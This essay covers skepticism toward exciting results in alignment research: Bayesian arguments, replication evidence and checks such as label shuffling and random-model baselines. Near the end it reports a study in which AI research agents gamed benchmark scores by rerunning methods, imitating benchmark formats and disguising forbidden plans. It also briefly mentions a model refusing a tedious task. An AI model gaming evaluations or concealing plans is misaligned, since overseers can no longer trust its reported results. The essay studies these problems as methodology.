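# Default skepticism toward exciting results in empirical alignment research

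## What the rule says and who teaches it

Some researchers who train newcomers to AI alignment teach them to treat an exciting result, one better than anyone expected, as probably wrong until they have tried hard to disprove it. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Empirical alignment research studies this problem through experiments. Researchers train an existing model further, prompt it or look inside it, and measure what happens.

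The rule's best-known advocate is Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that mechanistic interpretability means using a model's internals to understand it. These internals are the weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes as it processes a prompt. Researchers with access to a model can see all these numbers but don't know what they mean, so they have built tools to interpret them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to see how the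 model's behavior changes.

Nanda also mentors in MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors. Participants typically work full time for several months, meet with a mentor every week and write a paper. Nanda's mentees with no background in interpretability have often published at a top conference within a few months.

An interpretability researcher has many chances to go wrong. Experiments are fast, and Nanda tells beginners to aim for a new plot every few minutes when the setup allows it. At that pace a researcher sees hundreds of plots in a week, and a few will look striking by chance. Few people are around to catch the mistake. Nanda estimated in 2023 that the field had 30 to 50 people, and although it has grown since, the incentives to recheck other people's work are poor. Nanda regards a rigorous replication, or a well-executed failure to replicate,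 as a contribution to knowledge, but he concedes that many reviewers and researchers act as if they disagree.

Much of machine learning gets by with less skepticism. In *Zen and the Art of AI Research*, Jack Morris (2026) quotes Noam Shazeer's paper on SwiGLU, a building block for neural networks. Shazeer doesn't explain why the new designs work, and jokes that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Other people can still install a new building block and check whether it lowers a model's error rate, even if nobody knows why it does. An interpretability researcher often has no such fallback, because the explanation is itself the result, and a wrong explanation can come with plots that look as good as those for a right one.

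### Nanda's statements, 2023 to 2025

The earliest version of the rule is Neel Nanda's description of a mood, in The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda divides his work into three modes. In one, he assumes that a model has an understandable structure, guesses at it, and runs experiments that should succeed if the guess is right. In another, he has no guess, so he plots things and follows his curiosity until he has something to go on. He calls this gaining surface area and credits it with his biggest insights. The third mode begins when an experiment goes too well. He gets "kind of stressed", suspects himself of wishful thinking, and designs experiments that would show the truth to be more complicated. Alignment researchers call this red-teaming a result, which means looking for ways one's own finding could be false.

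The host took Nanda to mean that he thought he was wrong. Nanda corrected him, saying "I think I'm right, but I'm insecure about it." At this point the rule was a personal habit, and Nanda did not claim that a good result is more likely to be false than a dull one.

He already complained that other researchers come up with a number and decide it is big without asking what they would have got by shuffling the data, rotating it at random or just guessing. He called the missing comparison a baseline. In stricter usage, a baseline is a simpler or standard method that a new method has to beat. The shuffled version of an experiment is a control, because it removes the supposed cause and the effect should then disappear.

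By April 2025 he was teaching the habit. He wrote that having too little skepticism "just feels like doing research", so researchers don't notice it. He added that telling people to try harder at being skeptical mostly fails, which is why he wants checking to be a fixed part of the work. He estimated that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not skeptical enough. Among his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a simple and boring explanation for the results that the authors never tested.

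The estimate is a guess. Nanda doesn't name a sample of papers or give a standard for "useless" that a second reader could apply to the same papers to compare results. His estimate is decent evidence of how an experienced reader reacts to the literature, but much weaker evidence of what share of it is wrong. A paper can also be useless in his sense and still reach a true conclusion, if its experiments didn't rule out the alternative.

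The following month he applied the same thinking to writing up results in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (May 2025). He told authors to check their critical experiments before they start drafting and, if possible, to re-implement them "through alternate pathways". Ideally they would verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, with more checking for more surprising evidence. For key experiments, he tries to rewrite the code from scratch or reach the same conclusion by a somewhat different route. He wrote that when he reads other people's bold claims, he starts with a strong presumption that they are false and looks for flaws. If he finds one that the authors never checked, he generally moves on, but if they had already found and addressed it, he can find the paper "incredibly exciting".

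Nanda put the rule most bluntly in September 2025, in advice for people entering interpretability: "Excitement is evidence of bullshit." This goes further than the nervousness of 2023 because it counts excitement itself as evidence against a result. The argument is that most true results are dull, while a fair number of false ones are exciting. Nanda wants researchers to distrust an exciting result until they have seriously tried to refute it and can think of nothing else to try. This is a soft stopping point, since the beginners he was writing for run out of ideas sooner than experts do.

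He applies the rule unevenly across a project. During early exploration, a temporary false belief does little harm as long as tests follow quickly, and a researcher who is too skeptical to pursue unproven hunches will design worse experiments. A side claim that already seemed likely may need only a shallow check. He reserves heavy testing for the hypotheses the researcher wants to defend.

The same outlook affects which projects Nanda thinks are worth doing. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes his team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and toward work grounded in proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems he cares about. One attraction of these tasks is that a persuasive story about a model's internals is not enough to do well on them. In September 2025 he told newcomers that if a technique lets people do something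 they could not do before, that is reasonable evidence that they have learned something real, and it is "hard to fake".

### The slogan, and who else teaches the rule

People also pass on a shorter version of the rule, that an exciting result is a bug until proven otherwise. When attributed to Nanda, this appears to be a paraphrase. The closest he comes in print is "Assume you've made a mistake," in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, after which he asks what the mistake is. In the same piece, he has authors ask how surprised they would be if an experiment turned out to be "complete bullshit due to a bug, error, noise, misunderstanding, etc.," a list that includes bugs as one of several possible causes.

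A closer match comes from outside alignment. Lossfunk's *manifesto for doing good science in ai* is a statement of values by Paras Chopra, who founded Lossfunk as a lab for independent researchers. Chopra advises researchers to attribute a promising result to a mistake or misinterpretation, then look for what he calls the "bug" that produced it. His examples include coding errors, a lucky random seed, and unintentional p-hacking (trying analyses until one of them looks significant). He argues, much as Nanda does, that results that are both new and important are rare, so a researcher should start with a low expectation of having found one.

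The first version of Chopra's manifesto listed common pitfalls in AI research but left out the advice to check whether a good result is real. Chopra added it after a reader, Aditya D Silva, pointed out the omission. Another reader searched the text for "safe", "beneficial" and "align" and found nothing relevant to safety, so people can arrive at the rule without sharing alignment researchers' concerns.

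In *How to win a best paper award*, Nicholas Carlini (2026), a security researcher known for breaking other people's defenses against inputs designed to fool a model, tells researchers to run multiple trials, control for confounders, and run experiments to answer questions a skeptical reader might ask about the setup. He says he has more than once spent several hours on work whose only effect was to let him change "sometimes" to "usually". He also describes how a colleague, Anish Athalye, emailed him in 2017 to ask him to break a paper Athalye was still working on, which Carlini did.

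Carlini and Nanda agree that a warning achieves little by itself. Carlini wrote a paper on how to evaluate whether a model withstands such attacks, and he wanted readers to learn that "almost everyone gets it wrong, and you probably will too". He left that sentence out of the introduction because, he explains, readers would have thought "well, not me". Instead, he presented evidence until they reached the conclusion on their own. Nanda makes the same point about the view from the inside, for a different audience.

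Carlini and Nanda differ in emphasis, though. Carlini presents the extra experiments as part of the unreasonable effort that great papers take, and he wants them to convince a doubtful reader. He never says that a good result is presumptively false, and he warns against running every experiment related to an idea, because too many obscure the paper's point. Nanda thinks the person who most needs convincing is the researcher, who wants the result to be true. A researcher could follow Carlini's advice while feeling confident in the result, but Nanda would treat that confidence as a warning sign.

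It is harder to establish how widely other MATS mentors teach the rule. The explicit version, in which excitement is itself a warning sign, comes from Nanda. Carlini and Chopra write for machine learning researchers in general, and neither discusses MATS. It would be fair to say that the underlying caution is common among careful experimenters, while this stronger version is the teaching of one influential mentor.

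### Three things a "bug" can be

Strictly, a bug is an error that makes code do something the researcher didn't intend. People who repeat the slogan usually use the word more broadly, to mean what experimenters call an artifact, a result that comes from how someone ran or measured the experiment rather than from the thing under study. Artifacts arise in at least three very different ways, and an invented example of each appears below.

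A coding error can make a result look better than it is. For example, a researcher trains a probe to detect deceptive answers, using 80% of the examples for training and keeping 20% for the test. The script reshuffles all the examples before it picks the test set, so about four in five test examples were also in the training data. The probe scores 97%. A sanity check, a quick test whose answer is known in advance if the experiment works as intended, could have exposed the problem. A probe trained on randomly labeled examples should do no better than a coin flip on the test. This one would do far better because it could memorize the labels of the examples it trained on.

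Suppose the code is correct but the experiment lacks a control. A team places a page of ethical principles before every question, and the model gives fewer harmful answers. Nobody tests a page of gardening advice of the same length. If the gardening page works equally well, the ethical content didn't cause the improvement. Prompt length was a confound, a second factor that varied along with the one being tested and could explain the result by itself.

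An experiment can have clean code and good controls and still measure the wrong quantity. Suppose researchers train models to be more honest and score honesty by counting the answers in which the models admit uncertainty. After training, the models open every answer with "I'm not sure", even on questions they always get right. The score doubles in the trained models and not in the controls, but it measures hedging rather than honesty.

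A milder confusion of this kind came up when 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda. The host, Rob Wiblin, had read that probes detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but that people would "probably be a lot more impressed than they should be". The probes detected harmful user prompts, but a listener would take the figure to refer to harmful intentions in the model. Nanda's team had tested the probes on new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), but outsiders had not yet had much chance to attack them.

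Using one word for all three creates a practical problem, because they need different remedies. Reading the code line by line, or rewriting it from scratch, will expose the faulty test set but not the missing gardening page. A second team that writes flawless code to the same design will get the same misleading result and take it for confirmation. Nanda separates the two kinds of error when he ranks research skills by how long they take to learn. He rates spotting subtle bugs as medium to slow, and spotting "interpretability illusions", in which the results don't support the claims, as slow. A newcomer who takes the slogan literally, searches the code and finds it clean still hasn't checked whether the results support the claims.

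## Why an exciting result is more likely to be wrong

Nanda uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to argue for distrusting exciting results. How much to believe a claim after an experiment depends on the result and on the claim's prior, which is how plausible it was beforehand. Exciting claims tend to have low priors, because people find a result less exciting if they expected it.

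### The calculation

Suppose an experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If researchers use it to test 1,000 dull claims, half of them true, they get 400 true positives and 50 false positives, so a dull claim with a positive result is 89% likely to be true. If they test 1,000 exciting claims, of which only 50 are true, they get 40 true positives and 95 false positives. An exciting claim with a positive result is then only 30% likely to be true, even though the experiment is equally reliable.

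Nanda makes the argument in the other direction, starting with true and false results and comparing how many of each are exciting. His version also holds for the same numbers, where 9% of the true positives across both groups are exciting (40 of 440), compared with 66% of the false positives (95 of 145).

*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a shortcut, which is to multiply the odds before the study by the likelihood ratio, or how much more often true claims produce the result than false ones do. The ratio here is 80% over 10%, or 8, so odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19, which is about 30% again. In *My research process*, Nanda recommends an informal version, in which researchers ask whether an observation was more likely under one hypothesis than another, and not just whether their favorite predicted it. If the favorite and a boring explanation predict a plot equally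 well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the plot is not evidence for one over the other.

Checking a result works the same way. Suppose true results pass a certain check 95% of the time and false ones pass 20% of the time. Of the 135 exciting positives, 38 true ones and 19 false ones pass, so the chance that a result is true rises from 30% to 67%. Passing a second, independent check with the same pass rates raises it to about 90%.

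| Prior | After the positive result | After one check | After two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 30% | 67% | 90% |

The second check helps this much only if false results that passed the first check are no more likely than other false results to pass the second. This fails when the two checks share a flaw. Suppose both use the same mislabeled dataset, and 80% of the false results that passed the first check also pass the second. About 15 of the 19 false results then remain, along with 36 true ones, so the second check raises the probability that a result is true only from 67% to 70%.

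The prior matters a great deal, and it is a judgment call. A researcher who gave a claim a 20% chance of being true can be as confident after the first positive result as one who gave it 5% is after a further check. The quality of the original experiment matters too. If it gave positive results for only 1% of false claims, a claim that started at 5% would be 81% likely after a single positive result.

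### One-sided debugging

The calculation takes the false positive rate as given, but researchers can raise it without noticing if they look for bugs mainly when they dislike the result. Suppose a project's code has 20 bugs, of which 10 make the results look better for the hypothesis and 10 make them look worse. The researchers recheck the code after a disappointing plot but not after a pleasing one, so they catch 80% of the bugs that hurt the hypothesis and only 20% of those that favor it. Of the 10 bugs left, 8 favor the hypothesis, compared with half before debugging.

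*Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015), a feature in *Nature*, describes such a mistake by the statistician Andrew Gelman. He had co-authored a paper showing that Democratic candidates in the United States could win votes by moving slightly to the right on economic policy. Five years later an undergraduate, Yang Yang Hu, tried to replicate it and found that Gelman had the sign of one variable wrong. Gelman said that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which send people looking for the cause, but his results had looked reasonable, which made the error easier to miss.

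Some evidence suggests that researchers commonly check unexpected results more closely than expected ones. Nuzzo describes a 2004 study of three leading molecular biology laboratories. When results didn't match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment in 88% of cases, while they gave matching results little or no scrutiny. A 2011 analysis of more than 250 psychology papers found that over a tenth of the p-values were wrong. (A p-value is the chance of getting data at least this extreme if there were no effect.) Of the errors large enough to change whether a result counted as statistically significant, more than 90% favored what the researchers expected.

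These findings complicate Nanda's rule, because the scientists checked the results they expected less carefully, and few people expect an exciting result. One-sided debugging is a reason to distrust welcome results, including dull ones. Nanda's rule fits best when a result is both welcome and surprising, as when a team hopes its method will work and it does far better than anyone predicted.

Even when there is no bug, researchers can mislead themselves by tuning their own method more carefully than its rivals, just as they can by looking for bugs only when a result is disappointing. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of gains that researchers had credited to new neural network designs but that came from better tuning of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training. When the designs were tuned equally well, one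 that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

### What the replication crisis adds

Other sciences met both problems earlier. In the replication crisis of the 2010s, researchers repeated published studies, mainly in psychology and biomedicine, and often failed to get the published results. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had already supplied the theory. He wrote R for the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, 1 − β for the chance of detecting a true one (the study's power), and α for the chance that a false one looks positive. The probability that a positive finding is true is then

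(1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

With R = 1/19, power of 80% and α of 10%, this gives the same 30% as before. Ioannidis then added a bias term, u, for the share of analyses that should have come up empty but that researchers report as findings anyway, because of flaws in design, data, analysis or presentation. After some rearranging, his formula becomes

(1 − β + uβ)R / [(1 − β + uβ)R + α + u(1 − α)]

Bugs that make a result look better would count toward u. If u is 10%, the exciting claim falls from 30% to 19% and the dull one from 89% to 81%, so the exciting claim loses a much larger share of its credibility to the same sloppiness. Ioannidis concluded, much as Nanda did, that in most fields very large and very significant effects may be more likely to be "signs of large bias" than of discovery. He also named artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods of analysis were still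 experimental and people reported only the "best" results.

The formula can't show how many findings are false, because someone has to supply R and u. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect but called Ioannidis's proof partly circular, because under his model even good studies provide little evidence. Their objection weakens the claim in his title more than it weakens the comparison between dull and exciting claims, because at any given level of bias and study quality, a claim with a lower prior is still less likely to be true.

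*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how honest researchers can produce a large bias. It simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and analyzed them using choices that were common in the field. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding more participants if the first batch showed nothing, controlling for gender when it helped, and dropping one of three conditions raised the rate further, to 60.7% with all four practices combined. At that rate, a positive result would raise the probability of a claim with a 5% prior to only 8%, even if the experiment caught every true effect. Similar choices in an experiment with real participants produced the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger.

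An interpretability researcher also has many such choices, including which layer to study, which prompts to use, how strong to make a steering vector and which metric to report. Simmons and colleagues did not study machine learning, so their 60.7% figure is not an estimate for that field, but the same mechanism applies wherever researchers have several defensible options and prefer one outcome.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015) is the most direct test of Nanda's rule. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, usually with the original materials and enough participants to detect the original effect. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a positive result. If all those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the 97 replications should have been significant, but only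 35 were (36%). On average, the replications found effects half the original size. A larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 55% replicated.

The collaboration also recorded how surprising each original effect was. More surprising effects replicated less often, with a rank correlation of −0.244 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). This is weak support for the rule. Surprise accounts for about 6% of the variation in the rankings, and with 97 studies the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.05. The analysis was exploratory and included a dozen other characteristics, one of which, the original p-value, predicted replication better (−0.327).

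An effect's importance, which the collaboration judged partly by citations, was only weakly correlated with whether it replicated (−0.105). About 63% of the original findings with p-values below 0.001 replicated, against 18% of those above 0.04, and larger effects replicated more often than small ones. In psychology, then, readers had some reason to distrust a result for being surprising, but not for being important or strong. Strength may be less reassuring in machine learning, where a single bug can produce a huge effect on every run.

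### Replication in machine learning

Rerunning a machine-learning experiment can be as easy as starting a script, whereas rerunning a psychology study requires recruiting new people. This helps researchers catch results that are due to chance, because they can repeat a run with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and see whether the effect persists. But new seeds won't expose a bug that leaks test answers into the training data, because the leak will occur in every run.

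Ioannidis's formula shows that the extra runs can achieve little. In his 2007 reply to Goodman and Greenland, he noted that as random error shrinks toward zero, the chance that a finding is true rises only to 1 − u/(R + u). For the exciting claim, with bias u at 10%, unlimited seeds would raise that chance from 19% to 34%. A check that halved the bias would raise the upper limit to 51%.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, documented leaks of this kind in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The problem is therefore widespread, but the count isn't a failure rate, because they collected known cases rather than sampling papers at random. They also reexamined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression,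 a decades-old statistical method, and found that the advantage essentially disappeared once they corrected the errors.

Because code is easy to rerun, it has also become less clear what people mean by "replication". *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* argues that reproducing a paper's figures should be trivial when its authors release their code, and that matching them doesn't show that the effect is real.

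*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), an interpretability study, tried to reproduce on open models a finding that a language model writing poetry picks its rhyme word in advance and represents it at the line break. The researchers got a curve of the same shape when they intervened on the model, but none of their probes detected the planned word at the line break. They also found a flaw in their own metric, which counted a success whenever they steered the model toward a new rhyme and the line ended in the right rhyme group. Steering also made the model put the injected word at the start of the line, so lines that merely repeated the word counted as successes. Controlling for this reversed the sign of the effect, so more runs with the old metric would have made the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

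Nobody seems to have measured what share of interpretability or alignment findings fail to replicate. The closest figures measure other things. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, cites a 2019 study in which Raff reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. The strongest agent in *RECLAIM* reproduced 41% of papers when it had the code, data and trained weights, but only 12% when it had no code. Those two rates depend heavily on the agent's skill. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent failed on several papers whose results the researchers trusted, and explicitly declines to treat these failures as evidence against the original work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) found weak reproducibility in interpretability research done by AI agents.

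There is no measured replication rate for alignment research, partly because few people attempt replications. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes independent replications as uncommon in AI generally. Nanda's estimate that half of papers are useless therefore can't be compared with a measured rate, and the psychology figures can't substitute for one because the two fields use different methods and make different kinds of errors.

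### Does the rule penalize discovery?

One objection is that this rule works against the results science most needs. Major discoveries are surprising almost by definition, so a community that presumed surprising results false might ignore them or discourage people from looking for them.

Exciting results are still worth following up. A positive result raises the probability of the exciting claim from 5% to 30%, and a 30% chance of something important can easily justify another week of work. But because the prior is low, the claim needs more checking. Two good independent checks bring it to 90%, about where the dull claim stood after its first positive result. Until then, a researcher can pursue the idea and even bet on it, but shouldn't tell others that it is true.

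The objection is stronger when checking takes a lot of resources or the checks are poor. True results fail the check in the example 5% of the time, so requiring two checks would discard about one true discovery in ten. A team that kept adding checks and dropped a claim at the first failure would eventually discard most of its true discoveries. The Open Science Collaboration similarly warned against demanding maximum reproducibility from the start of a line of research, and wrote that a healthy discipline "will have many false starts".

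Dull and null results need checking too. In the example, the experiment gives a null result for 550 of the 1,000 dull claims, and 100 of those 550 are true. Bugs would add to these misses. If a researcher adds a steering vector at the wrong layer, the model's behavior may not change, and the researcher may conclude that the vector doesn't work. Ioannidis called the general problem reverse bias and thought it less common than the ordinary kind, though he had no good large-scale evidence. A false null can be harder to correct than a false discovery, because an exciting claim attracts people who want to build on it or refute it, while a null result often ends the project.

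## How to check a result, and when to stop

Suppose a team trains a probe to detect deceptive answers, and it correctly classifies 97% of a test set in which half the answers are honest and half are deceptive. Guessing would get 50%. The team can check this result in several ways. It makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work, because if the result fails it, the team can skip the rest.

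### Reading examples and shuffling labels

The team can begin by reading about 50 randomly chosen answers alongside the probe's classifications. The answers labeled deceptive should be deceptive, and should otherwise resemble the honest ones. The team might find that many of the "lies" are honest mistakes, or that most of them open with the same phrase. A sample this small will usually reveal common problems but will often miss rare ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 50 answers will almost certainly include a wrong one, but if 1% are wrong, there is about a 60% chance that they include none. The sample has to be random because many datasets are sorted, and the first 50 rows may all cover one topic.

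In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Ehud Reiter recommends spending an hour or two checking the data, the model's outputs and the scores. When his project team tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, all five had bugs, reporting errors or similar problems. In one case, two systems had identical scores because of a bug in how someone had prepared their outputs. Five papers are too few to estimate the field's error rate, but they suggest that such errors are easy to find once someone looks.

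Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, gave junior colleagues similar advice in April 2026. He also wants them to know a few basic numbers, such as averages, spreads and the length of a model's reasoning. In one project he worked on, the model's reasoning had been turned off by accident. In another example, Claude Opus 4 is asked to write out every move of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,023 moves. It refuses, calling the task tedious, but shows that it knows the algorithm. Someone who saw only the score of zero would conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzle.

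Next, the team can shuffle the labels, so that they no longer relate to the answers, and retrain the probe. Accuracy should average 50% over several shuffles, although with 200 test examples a single run can easily land between 43% and 57%. A much higher average suggests that test examples have leaked into the training set. If four-fifths of them have, a probe that memorizes its training data will score about 90% on the shuffled labels.

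The team has to shuffle the labels before it splits the data, so that both copies of a repeated example carry the same random label. If it shuffles only the training labels and scores the probe against the true ones, accuracy will average 50% despite the leak, because a memorized label will be right only half the time. The test can also miss a leak if the probe is too simple to memorize its training data, so searching for duplicates directly is worthwhile.

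Shuffling the labels doesn't expose confounds. If deceptive answers are longer than honest ones, a probe can score 97% by tracking length. Shuffled labels have no relationship to length, so this probe's accuracy will fall to 50%, just as a real lie detector's would.

### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

To look for confounds, the team can train a simple classifier on only the words of the prompts and answers, not the model's activations. If the probe detects something that can't be predicted from the wording, the classifier should score much lower, perhaps 65%. If the classifier gets 96%, the probe's 97% is little evidence that it detects anything beyond the text. The model may still represent deception internally, but to show that, the team would need a dataset in which honest and deceptive answers are worded alike.

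The comparison is fair only if the team tunes the classifier as carefully as the probe. Even then, a low classifier score doesn't rule out every confound, because a classifier that counts words will miss cues that depend on word order. Nanda similarly says that to convince people to use a steering vector, researchers have to show that it works better than changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

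### Repeating the experiment on a random model

The team can also train the same probe on an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Accuracy should fall well below 97%, though not necessarily to 50%, because the untrained model's activations still contain information about the words in the input. If the probe still gets 94%, the team can't attribute its success to anything the original model learned about deception. A large drop would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the probe may rely on something else the original model learned, such as how to tell fiction from fact.

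Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this check well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo's team replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained classifiers on shuffled labels. Either change should greatly alter a map that reflects what a classifier has learned. Simple gradient maps passed, but maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. People had found the failing maps convincing partly because the outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", whether or not the classifier used it.

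*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar embarrassment in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and standard analyses at the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

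Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-model check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe each feature. That model then read texts with some words highlighted and used its description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. The more accurate its judgments, the more interpretable the feature was rated. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

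In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. But features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while features from later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so it can score well without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues concluded that high average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned features. They did not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

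Earlier, in 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores did separate trained from random models, but their models had only one layer. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in small models, and it narrowed as the models grew. A metric that passes this check on a small model may therefore fail it on a large one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. One version is only partly random, because each feature's direction can move until its cosine similarity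 to the starting point falls to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. The comparison still counts against the metrics, because the scores barely differ between limited and full training.

### New topics, ablations and a second implementation

If the probe has passed so far, the team can test it on topics outside its training data. If it was trained on questions about geography and history, its accuracy on medical questions and sales conversations should drop somewhat but stay far above 50%. A fall to 58% would mean that the probe had learned cues specific to the original topics. A good score can still mislead if the same confound is present in every topic, for example because the team produced all the deceptive answers by instructing the model to lie.

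New data is also a chance to drop the artificial balance between honest and deceptive answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in real use, and the probe is wrong 3% of the time on both kinds. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 97 of the 100 deceptive ones along with 2,997 honest ones, so only about 3% of its alarms will be correct. The 97% figure was accurate, but a company monitoring its model would want to know how often an alarm is correct.

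An ablation removes one part of a method to see whether it matters. If the team believes the probe works because it combines activations from five layers, using only one layer should lower its accuracy. If accuracy stays at 97%, the explanation is wrong even though the probe works. In one method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, a random vector later proved as effective as the supposedly meaningful one. Ablations can mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone has no effect even though the method needs at least one of them. They also won't reveal a confound in the data, since every version of the probe can rely on it.

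The most laborious check is for someone else to rewrite the experiment's code from a description, without seeing the original. The new version should score within a few points of the original 97%. If it gets 80%, one of the two programs probably has a bug, or the description leaves out a choice that mattered. Matching scores are weak evidence, though, if both programs use the same mislabeled dataset.

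### Errors that don't crash the program

Some mistakes are common enough to check for specifically. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says the one he sees most often in empirical alignment work happens when people fine-tune a model on example chats. They usually want the model to learn only the assistant's replies, so the training code should ignore errors in predicting the user's messages. Many people forget this and train the model to write both sides of the conversation. Marks sees this mistake in almost every project he supervises.

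One reader replied to Marks that a friend had made this mistake in 2021 with a customer-service model, which then made an inappropriate sexual comment in front of a potential customer. The friend later found that a user had once written the comment to the model. Marks would be mildly surprised if the mistake often had strange effects in ordinary commercial training, and thinks it matters mainly in research. If the team got its deceptive answers by fine-tuning a model to lie, for example, the mistake could be a confound, because any difference from the original model might come from learning to imitate users.

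The wrong chat format can also distort a result without causing an error message. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers that show where each turn starts and ends. If an experiment leaves the markers out, the model still produces fluent text, but it may behave differently from the model people actually use. Another common error is to fine-tune on replies that lack the end marker, so the model doesn't learn when to stop. A researcher can catch most of these errors by printing one example exactly as the model receives it, with the parts that count toward the training loss highlighted.

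### Predictions and an obnoxious skeptic

A failed check is easier to explain away when nobody has said in advance what would count as failure. Nanda recommends informal preregistration, which means keeping track of which claims the researchers made before they saw the results. The probe team could write down that it expects the text-only classifier to score below 75% and the probe to score above 80% on new topics. It could also write down that it will drop its claim if the classifier scores above 90%. If the classifier then scores 92%, the team will find it harder to decide afterward that 92% is acceptable.

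To find further tests, Nanda suggests imagining an obnoxious skeptic who keeps finding reasons not to believe the result. The skeptic might say that the probe detects instructions to lie rather than lies. The team could then collect cases in which the model was told to lie but answered truthfully. If the probe flags those answers too, the skeptic is right. Nanda also suggests giving the argument to a language model and saying that a friend wrote it and wants brutal feedback, though he thinks this probably won't work.

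### Code and experiments by AI

Nanda advises people to re-implement key experiments by hand if they mostly "vibe-coded" them, meaning an AI wrote the code and they didn't study it closely. He gave this advice in September 2025, and coding models have improved since, but the advice applies even if AI makes no more mistakes than people do. A researcher who hasn't read the code may not know which experiment it ran, and rewriting it by hand forces them to make every choice deliberately.

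AI agents can now run whole experiments, which gives them opportunities to game the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 compete for high benchmark scores by inventing training methods to reduce problems such as deception in smaller models. An AI monitor searched the records of 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping noise would raise its score. In 10, agents built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8 they tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only the reruns succeeded, and just one reached the top three on its leaderboard.

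People can also fool themselves by rerunning an experiment and keeping the best score. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their comparison of an AI with human researchers, where the AI's result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

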